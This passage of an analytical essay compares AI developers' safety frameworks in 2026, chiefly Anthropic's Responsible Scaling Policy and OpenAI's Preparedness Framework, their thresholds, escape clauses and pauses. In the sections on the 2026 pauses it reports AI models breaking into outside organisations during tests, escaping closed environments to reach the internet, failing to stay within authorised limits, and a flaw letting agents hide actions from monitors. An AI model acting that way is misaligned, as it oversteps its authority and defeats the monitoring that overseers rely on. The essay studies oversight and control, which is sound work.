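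Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, keeps the reasons in its changelog. The danger from biological and chemical weapons at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, which gets round a model's safeguards on nearly any request, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It added that few employees could steal the model. But an insider who published stolen weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, so the argument depends on such a theft being very unlikely.

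Anthropic amended the rule publicly and gave reasons. The problem is that the amendment made the rule easier to meet just before the company had to meet it. Anthropic did not state in the changelog whether its security would have satisfied the older wording. If it would have, the change had little practical effect on the release; otherwise, the amendment had the same effect as a waiver, but Anthropic did not have to admit that it needed one.

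### Claude Opus 4.6 and a subjective judgement

The next difficulty was classifying a model. Under version 2, a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to produce an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

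On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It acknowledged that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. When it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every model clearly more capable than that one.

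If the model had crossed the threshold, the decision would count as reclassification, like recording the nurse's absence as survey work, but there is no evidence that it had. Anthropic disclosed its doubts, and the sabotage report supplied at least part of what an affirmative case would have contained. But the same company built the model, interpreted the evidence and would have borne the burden of a different answer, so outsiders had to take the classification largely on trust.

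Two weeks later, Version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4 and kept a single, much higher threshold for automated research. This amendment made it unnecessary to judge whether a model met the earlier rule.

### What version 3.0 kept and what it gave up

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor described the old policy as a "binary trigger" and reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. The new text separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table gives the main points of version 3.4.

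| A model that can | Anthropic's plan for itself | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security against attacks by states |
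| Carry out sabotage from a position of trust | Describe its abilities, behaviour and monitoring in public reports | A strong argument that it will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, keep central logs of AI development, test the model's behaviour and publish reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers theft by leading states, malicious insiders and dangerous goals in the model |

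Anthropic gave up its promise to have stronger protections ready before stronger models, though it did not lower any protection already in place. RAND SL4 security, which is intended to stop state attackers and which the old policy had reserved for a later ASL, now appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic kept some rules but removed the stated consequence for breaking them, and Williams and Freund write that it is unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to carry out its own plan.

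An appendix retains two conditional promises to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model and it cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. If only one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

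For most other improvements, the policy relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that are not "hard commitments". One goal was to find jailbreaks as effectively as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company compared its automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September. Anthropic set the target and, under the roadmap, grades its own progress.

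### Who approves a risky decision and who checks it

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes the dangers of its models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally give final approval and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's public mission.

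The policy sets a stricter procedure for arguments based on what it calls marginal risk. Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world but want to continue because rivals would create most of that risk anyway. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report, which must also compare Anthropic with its competitors, set out the benefits of continuing and describe what the company has done to seek regulation. At NASA, by contrast, the manager who waived the launch constraint did not need his superiors' approval. However, the board and the Trust still belong to the organisation that wants permission, and the safeguard works only if someone acknowledges that marginal risk was a major reason for continuing.

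Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review, and it must approve the reviewers, who may have no financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers have 30 days to comment and can criticise the company publicly, but they cannot stop it. They can receive the report up to a week after the board does, so their findings may arrive after the decision.

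About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. In September 2026 the company promised to give evaluators working inside it access like that of employees, and it has since begun to admit them. In December, thezvi welcomed the step in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but thought AI companies had not given evaluators all the access they had promised, partly because they wanted to protect their intellectual property.

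### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by the summer.

| Version and date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel weapons and the rules for reports on individual models |
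| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Revised the research threshold again, required disclosure of redactions and narrowed access to fully unredacted reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees |

Under version 3.4, the most recent known version, a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress reaches double its earlier pace, automated research is probably the cause, and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if AI normally improves ninefold in a year, measured in effective compute, it would have to improve 81-fold.

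Suppose progress without AI's help slows to threefold a year, but AI tools bring it back to ninefold. The tools have then doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been. Under version 3.4 this does not cross the threshold, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argued that the trend might simply continue in such a case, and that it wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway improvement. The reasoning is defensible, but the conditional promises to delay and the compulsory outside review both depend on this definition, so each refinement of it also changes when they apply.

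### The case for giving up the promise

Version 3.0 rests partly on the claim that attaching a costly consequence to a finding distorts the record. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. Williams and Freund say this created an incentive not to declare the threshold crossed, which could mislead the public about the risk. Like a nurse in Udaipur just over the absence limit, a developer has reason to prefer the lower classification when the evidence allows either, though far more money is at stake for the developer.

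The evidence is often consistent with either high or low risk. Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing the tests does not prove that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, and these studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. It had adopted safeguards as a precaution in such cases. This was feasible at ASL-3, but the next levels would require more resources, and in a report the research organisation RAND considered the most demanding security level, SL5, "currently not possible".

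The other argument is that one developer's pause may not make the world safer. An illustration shows what it depends on. Let r be the risk from each use of a careful developer's model, s the risk from each use of its rivals' models, and d the share of its users who switch to those rivals during a pause. The pause reduces the total risk if

d × s < r.

If the rivals' models are twice as risky, a pause helps only if fewer than half of the users switch. If they are equally risky, it helps unless everyone switches. The argument against pausing is therefore strongest for a developer that is much safer than its competitors, though every developer would like to believe that it is. The formula leaves out a pause's effect on the speed of research and its value as a signal. Williams and Freund thought that a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have prompted others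 to act.

An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic also blamed slow government action and a political climate hostile to regulation. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

### What the critics wanted from a commitment

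Critics mainly complain that Anthropic benefited from a promise it could withdraw. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. These assurances may have led people to take jobs at Anthropic or argue less strongly for regulation. Hubinger later replied that he had only said what the conditions were and had never claimed that they would not change.

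Both statements can be true because Anthropic can amend its own commitment, which makes the commitment weaker. The board must approve changes after consulting the Trust, but a new version may take effect the day it is published, without the delay that Kydland and Prescott recommended. The company's leaders can therefore drop a promise to pause if they no longer want to keep it.

Most of the critics did not ask Anthropic to honour the old text at any cost. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable" and thought abandoning it was right, but wanted the company held responsible for having made the promise. thezvi agreed that admitting the change early was better than quietly breaking the rule later. He objected that the old escape clause had applied when a rival went first and the added risk was small, whereas Anthropic was now prepared to reach the thresholds first. His objection is a little too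 strong, since the appendix still requires a delay when the company has a clear lead with a highly capable model. But that requirement applies only at the highest threshold, and Anthropic decides whether its lead is clear.

Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, defended the revision as an attempt to find the firm commitments that would achieve the most in a political environment worse than the company had expected. He thought the new transparency, which involved third parties, still had "some heft". Habryka answered that nobody can find out which firm commitments work best by making them and then replacing them.

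Williams and Freund had mixed views on the change. They first reacted negatively, because dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more favourable after studying the new text, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They thought Anthropic could have kept the pledge and either fallen behind or used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. They preferred that Anthropic change the policy openly and take on new reporting duties, including for models it uses only internally.

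They also had reservations, because Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress, and other developers might copy the weaker promises without the reports. They suggested that Anthropic could have committed to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any model above a certain level of ability, neither of which would have depended on what competitors did.

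### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic paused some of its work within months of dropping its promise to pause. At the end of July, after a review of 141,000 test runs, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during security tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic's 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, announced that the company had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some of the riskier training for several weeks.

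Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams had stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its earlier work. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also built a tool that automatically blocks a model's apparent attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. The tool comes closer to an automatic consequence than anything in the policy, because it ends the task without waiting for a person to decide.

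A larger delay followed on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to move technical staff to safety projects and better protect its model weights. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said the company had postponed training proactively, not in response to a particular danger.

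The published policy did not require any of this. It mandates delays in two scenarios that depend on how Anthropic compares with its competitors, and neither mentions a model escaping from a test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the company's recent steps voluntary and unilateral. Since version 3.1, the policy has expressly left Anthropic free to pause when it sees fit. Anthropic used its discretion to be stricter than its rules, whereas officials in Udaipur and Karnataka had used theirs to be more lenient.

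The pauses are evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, that Anthropic would never again let safety interfere with business. In the spring, thezvi had promised to admit publicly he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Amodei described the delays as costly. But six weeks is short, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares, which had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, rose on the news. The episode therefore reveals little about what Anthropic would do if a pause threatened its position.

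A voluntary pause also gives outsiders little to check. Under the old rule, they could have asked whether the safeguards for a given ASL were in place before training resumed. In November Anthropic announced a length of time and a list of projects, and Anthropic will decide whether six weeks were enough. Amodei wrote that the company hopes to formalise its steps over time. Version 3.4 contains no 14-day waiting period, so until Anthropic adds one, it can shorten or abandon the wait without amending the policy.

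## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, still had a written rule about halting development that summer, when one of the company's models approached the highest danger level. OpenAI stopped or slowed some of its work several times between July and October, so outsiders can compare what it did with what it had promised. The rule accounts for only some of these pauses, and OpenAI itself decided when the rule applied.

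### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prevent "severe harm", such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. The table gives the cyberattack thresholds, which mattered most in 2026.

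| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important security flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
| What OpenAI must do before release | Put in safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The same |
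| What OpenAI must do during development | Apply a published list of security controls | Put in safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, and halt development until it has specified controls that meet a Critical standard |

The duty to halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" the necessary controls, so the company can end it by writing a standard, though it must then meet that standard. The 2025 framework lists the security controls for High models in detail but has no equivalent list for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

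### From a test score to a decision

A model passes through a chain of decisions before release:

1. Staff run automated tests. A score above a level set in advance suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold.
2. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for more research.
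3. If the model has crossed it, staff write a second report on how the model could cause severe harm and how well the safeguards would prevent this.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them.
5. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

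Only the levels set for the automated tests resemble a fixed trigger, and a score above them doesn't determine the classification. OpenAI bases that on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are. The group must also decide what counts as a well-defended system, how many count as "many" and whether an attack is new. Part of the Critical threshold for AI research is more precise. One way to cross it is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

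The safeguards are no easier to judge, because OpenAI gives no figure for a "sufficiently" small risk. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, has a numerical guideline for the extra risk that a waiver may add. The framework also sets no deadline when the group asks for more research, so a model can remain unclassified until the research is done.

The framework has no separate procedure for waivers, but the chief executive can achieve much the same by accepting "any residual risks". He appoints the members of the advisory group for one-year terms and can decide without the group. OpenAI must document the group's decisions and reasons. It also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but not for a decision to continue training. The board is the main check, but the chief executive's decision stands unless the board acts.

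Commercial pressure was already an issue when OpenAI adopted this version of the framework in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the update followed reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness, said automation had helped OpenAI strike "a good balance".

### If a rival releases a dangerous model first

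OpenAI's escape clause applies if another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that this has happened, it may adjust its own requirements for that kind of ability. It must also judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. It promises to share information that supports its claim to have stronger safeguards.

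These conditions are stricter in some respects than those in Anthropic's old clause, which also applied if a rival was about to cross a threshold. But the minimum level of safeguards still depends on the least careful competitor. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI normally required an 8. If a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards worth 3, the comparison would allow OpenAI to go down to 4. If the rival then dropped to 1, OpenAI could go down to 2. The only other requirement would be for OpenAI itself to judge that overall risk had not meaningfully increased, which becomes easier as the rival's model becomes more dangerous.

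Rivals also affect ordinary decisions, without a public announcement. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. A dangerous model from another company could therefore lead the group to accept safeguards it would otherwise reject, without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements.

OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its two August statements about the pauses. It tightened its requirements instead, so the events of 2026 did not test this part of the framework.

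### A second framework for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI also published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It uses three risk tiers, and the top tier for cyberattacks is worded almost the same as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold. Its definition of severe harm is broader and includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, such as a model evading its developer's restrictions.

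The two frameworks apply together. When OpenAI announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework mainly covers released models, though in some cases it also covers internal use when a model might get around oversight.

OpenAI also said it had sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. This practice became important in August.

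### The Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

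OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the training and internal use of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest activities. It did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. OpenAI was exercising targeting discretion, as pollution officers did in Gujarat. Those officers already knew about many of the worst polluters, whereas OpenAI had misjudged which activities were dangerous.

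The attack did not trigger any written duty to pause. The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework depend on what a model can do, not on whether it has caused an incident. If OpenAI has evidence that safeguards are failing, it must check the evidence and review the safeguards, but it doesn't have to stop work in the meantime. The newer framework refers to a plan for investigating and containing incidents, which also leaves the choice of measures to OpenAI.

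OpenAI nevertheless paused a large part of its research immediately after the incident. It stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each project before letting it resume. Managers chose to do this, although doing nothing would have been hard to justify.

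The attack also raised the question of whether the model had already reached the Critical level. The model broke out of a test and into another company's systems, which looks rather like carrying out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. But the answer depends on how well defended those systems were and how original the attack was, and the framework doesn't define what counts as well defended or original.

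OpenAI did not accept that any model had reached the Critical level in July. In August it said that Astra, a more capable model still in development, had played no part in the attack, and that the company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It did not separately rate the unreleased model that had escaped. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes the company's later claim, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. Even if correct, this claim doesn't settle the classification, because the thresholds are based on what a model can do with its usual refusals almost entirely removed.

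### What set off each pause

The table lists the main events of 2026 and compares OpenAI's decisions with its written rules.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Written trigger or managers' choice |
|---|---|---|
| July | Paused some research after the Hugging Face attack | Choice |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and paused work on it that did not meet new security requirements | Written trigger, after a judgement about the evidence |
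| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold | Mostly choice |
| 28 August | Started the largest run again | Choice |
| 1 September | Formally classified Astra as Critical | Judgement about the evidence |
| 3 September | Began to release Astra | Decision under the rules for release |
| 20 September | Stopped training its most capable models after one gained limited internet access | Choice |
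| 28 September | Was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, according to press reports | Unclear |
| 1 October | Resumed training | Choice |

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its conclusion about Astra the night before, based on internal tests and expert assessments. It introduced stricter security controls, began monitoring Astra whenever it worked as an agent, and paused activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own model could do.

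Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework, which is mostly right. The framework requires additional safeguards during development for models that have reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. Doubt about Astra could therefore trigger this requirement before any formal classification.

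It is less clear whether OpenAI also had to halt all development of Astra. Some training and testing continued under the new controls. On a strict reading of the framework, OpenAI should have stopped all development of a model that might be Critical until it had a full Critical standard. On a looser reading, the requirement to halt applied only after a formal classification, or ended once OpenAI specified the new controls. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the standard, so outsiders cannot easily tell when it was complete.

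### Why doubt can be a good trigger

A rule that applies when a company cannot rule out a danger reverses the usual burden of proof. Let p be the probability that a model is Critical. Let H be the expected harm from continuing without stricter controls if it is, and C the wasted cost of those controls if it is not. The controls are worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as p > C/(C + H).

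If the harm would be 19 times the wasted cost, the controls are worthwhile at any probability above 5%. The probability would have to exceed 50% if the harm and the cost were equal. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a company might act long before it is confident that a model is dangerous.

Robodebt also attached a consequence to missing evidence, with very bad results. The people who received its letters often could not obtain old payslips, whereas OpenAI could run more tests on Astra and remove the restrictions later if the doubt proved unfounded. The weakness of OpenAI's rule is that the company estimates p itself. A manager who wants to continue can argue that p is 4% instead of 6%, and nobody outside the company has the test results to contradict that.

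### The August pause and the release of Astra

By 18 August OpenAI had gone further than the rule for Critical models required. It had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tried smaller ones and gathered evidence about how the models behaved. Many projects involving Astra or cyberattacks also remained paused.

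Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI described these measures as part of a broader tightening as models became more capable, not simply a reaction to the attack. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not continue their projects until the projects met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). That condition is firmer than a fixed-length pause, such as the six weeks Anthropic announced in November, because a project that makes no progress on security stays paused. OpenAI still wrote the requirements and decided whether a project met them.

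The largest run resumed on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further tests had led it to classify Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI began the release two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called GPT-6 Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT customers. OpenAI restricted the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers and acknowledged that this would also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

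The framework allows the release of a Critical model if the safeguards are good enough, so the short interval was not in itself a breach. But OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had such a model, and it classified and released Astra while still rewriting the document. That expectation was weaker than a promise, and the new controls may have been stricter than anything in an earlier revision would have been. Still, the 2025 text contained no Critical standard that outsiders could use to judge the safeguards.

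### September and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The new controls did not prevent another escape. On 20 September a research model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. It reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding their activity from its monitors.

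The Preparedness Framework ties halts to a model's classification, so it required neither this pause nor the one in July. It also contained no test that OpenAI had to pass before resuming. The company's account of the repairs became public on 23 October, about three weeks after training restarted.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

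The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was about a release rather than training. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI was shelving a public release planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. In November OpenAI gave Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

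OpenAI may have been applying the written rule. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least High, OpenAI could release it only with safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk, and it is harder to show that safeguards do this when a model exceeds its authority. The company may also have applied newer, stricter standards that are not in the framework. In either case the default favoured caution, because a model stays unreleased until someone approves it, whereas training continues by default.

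### Caution beyond the rule and control over its timing

On several occasions, OpenAI used its discretion to be more cautious than its written rules required. If managers had waited for a formal Critical classification, the framework would have given them no reason to pause research in July, and they could have kept training other models in August. A rigid rule based on test scores would have missed the July incident, because the company had underestimated the model. The pauses were also expensive, and OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

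The same discretion let OpenAI decide when to classify Astra as Critical. It acknowledged on 7 August that Astra might be Critical but did not classify it that way until 25 days later, when it was almost ready to release the model. The classification therefore never led to a complete halt in development. The published record fits two explanations. The additional tests may have taken several weeks, or OpenAI may have delayed the classification until its safeguards were ready because an earlier one could have forced it to stop.

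The delay probably did less harm than one would expect from the dates, since OpenAI had applied its strictest security controls to Astra in the meantime. The label's main practical effects had already begun, so the company had little to gain from postponing it. The timing of the first warning may matter more, because the duty to add safeguards applies as soon as OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical. Only OpenAI knows when its staff first had good reason to expect this.

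In September, the Michael Dukakis Institute, which advocates a public registry of AI capabilities, credited OpenAI with disclosing facts against its own interest. It objected that the company had both written the Critical threshold and assessed whether Astra met it. A registry would at least date each classification and preserve the evidence for it. But if the company supplied all the entries, a late classification would also be entered late.

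Like Anthropic's, these pauses did not test what the company would do if caution meant losing its market position. Axios noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work but that neither was stopping. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a good time to slow down". But in July OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the Preparedness Framework. According to The Next Web, the company described this as streamlining before a possible stock market listing.

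### Monitoring, safety cases and reviews since August

OpenAI has replaced some of the staff discretion that failed in July with general monitoring requirements. It must now monitor all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Since 7 August it has also had to monitor every other internal use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

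Automated systems look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The default is therefore to pause, but a person still has to carry it out. OpenAI has since built a system that quickly stops research runs when instructed to, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

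In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced models). Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which is a detailed, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. Operators in other dangerous industries already write safety cases.

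A binding requirement of this kind would change the default, because a run without an adequate safety case would have to stop even if nobody had classified the model as Critical. OpenAI has not adopted one. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult. A written case can also be weak. Marshall's managers recorded technical reasons for flying the shuttle with damaged rings, and the manager who wanted to continue was the one who accepted them.

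*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by 18 November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research in closed environments to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and OpenAI monitors them in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. The emphasis on earlier stages is consistent with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), in which the AI Security Institute, a British government body, argued that risks now arise during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices meant to manage them.

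OpenAI has not made clear who may grant exceptions to these reviews. In November it wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, but this wording does not require either to approve them. Under the 2025 framework the chief executive can accept a remaining risk, and the board can overrule him. Nothing suggests that the company has given this power to anyone else.

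OpenAI had not published a revised framework by mid-November, three months after announcing that it was rewriting the old one. In September it was still working on a way to codify safety cases. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari still described the existing Preparedness Framework as the basis of the company's tests. Until OpenAI publishes a new version, many of its strictest requirements exist only in blog posts and internal rules, which it can change without following the framework's amendment procedure.

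## Other developers' frameworks and the law behind them

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI wrote their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. Since January 2026, though, California has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and since August the European Union has been able to fine developers that break its AI rules. These laws make it riskier for a developer to ignore its framework, but do less to stop the developer from loosening it.

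### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (2026) dates from 7 April. xAI, which develops the Grok models, put its current framework (2026) into effect on 30 June. The table compares how the three companies handle decisions and exceptions.

| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
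|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold | Nobody named; experts take part "as needed" | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk "will assign a risk threshold" | Nobody named; the decision reflects "an overall judgment" |
| Who may accept the remaining risk | "The appropriate governance function" | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Nobody named; risks must be "determined to be acceptable" |
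| Can rivals' conduct relax a requirement? | Yes, for example if similar models "have few mitigations" | No express provision | No express provision |
| Does the company promise to publish departures? | No; it assesses its own adherence | No; staff report them internally | No; it reports incidents to authorities where the law requires |

Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for each capability threshold, but accepts a lower level if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if the company judges that the benefits of releasing the model's weights outweigh the risks. A model that meets either condition complies with the framework, so an auditor looking for exemptions would find none. OpenAI's escape clause at least requires the company to announce an adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, while Google DeepMind's framework requires neither.

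Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its capability thresholds, to warn that a model may soon cross one. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that the capability threshold is still distant and the risk acceptable, its response may include moving the alert threshold. That is sensible if the alert threshold was badly placed, but the company that wants to continue also decides whether the alert was false. For small releases to trusted testers, the company can skip the full capability assessment if its governance function accepts the remaining risk.

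Google DeepMind's framework requires safeguards against misuse only before an external release. For models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control, it also requires safeguards for risky internal uses, but not for further development. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, and neither requirement clearly covers testing. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, found the new version better overall but called its governance section "thin" and noted its reliance on internal judgment.

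Meta's framework names the two officers responsible, which makes it easier to hold someone to account. But one passage lets either officer approve a release, which contradicts another that requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Employees can report breaches anonymously, but the reports go to an internal governance team and to the same two officers, who may have approved the decision being reported.

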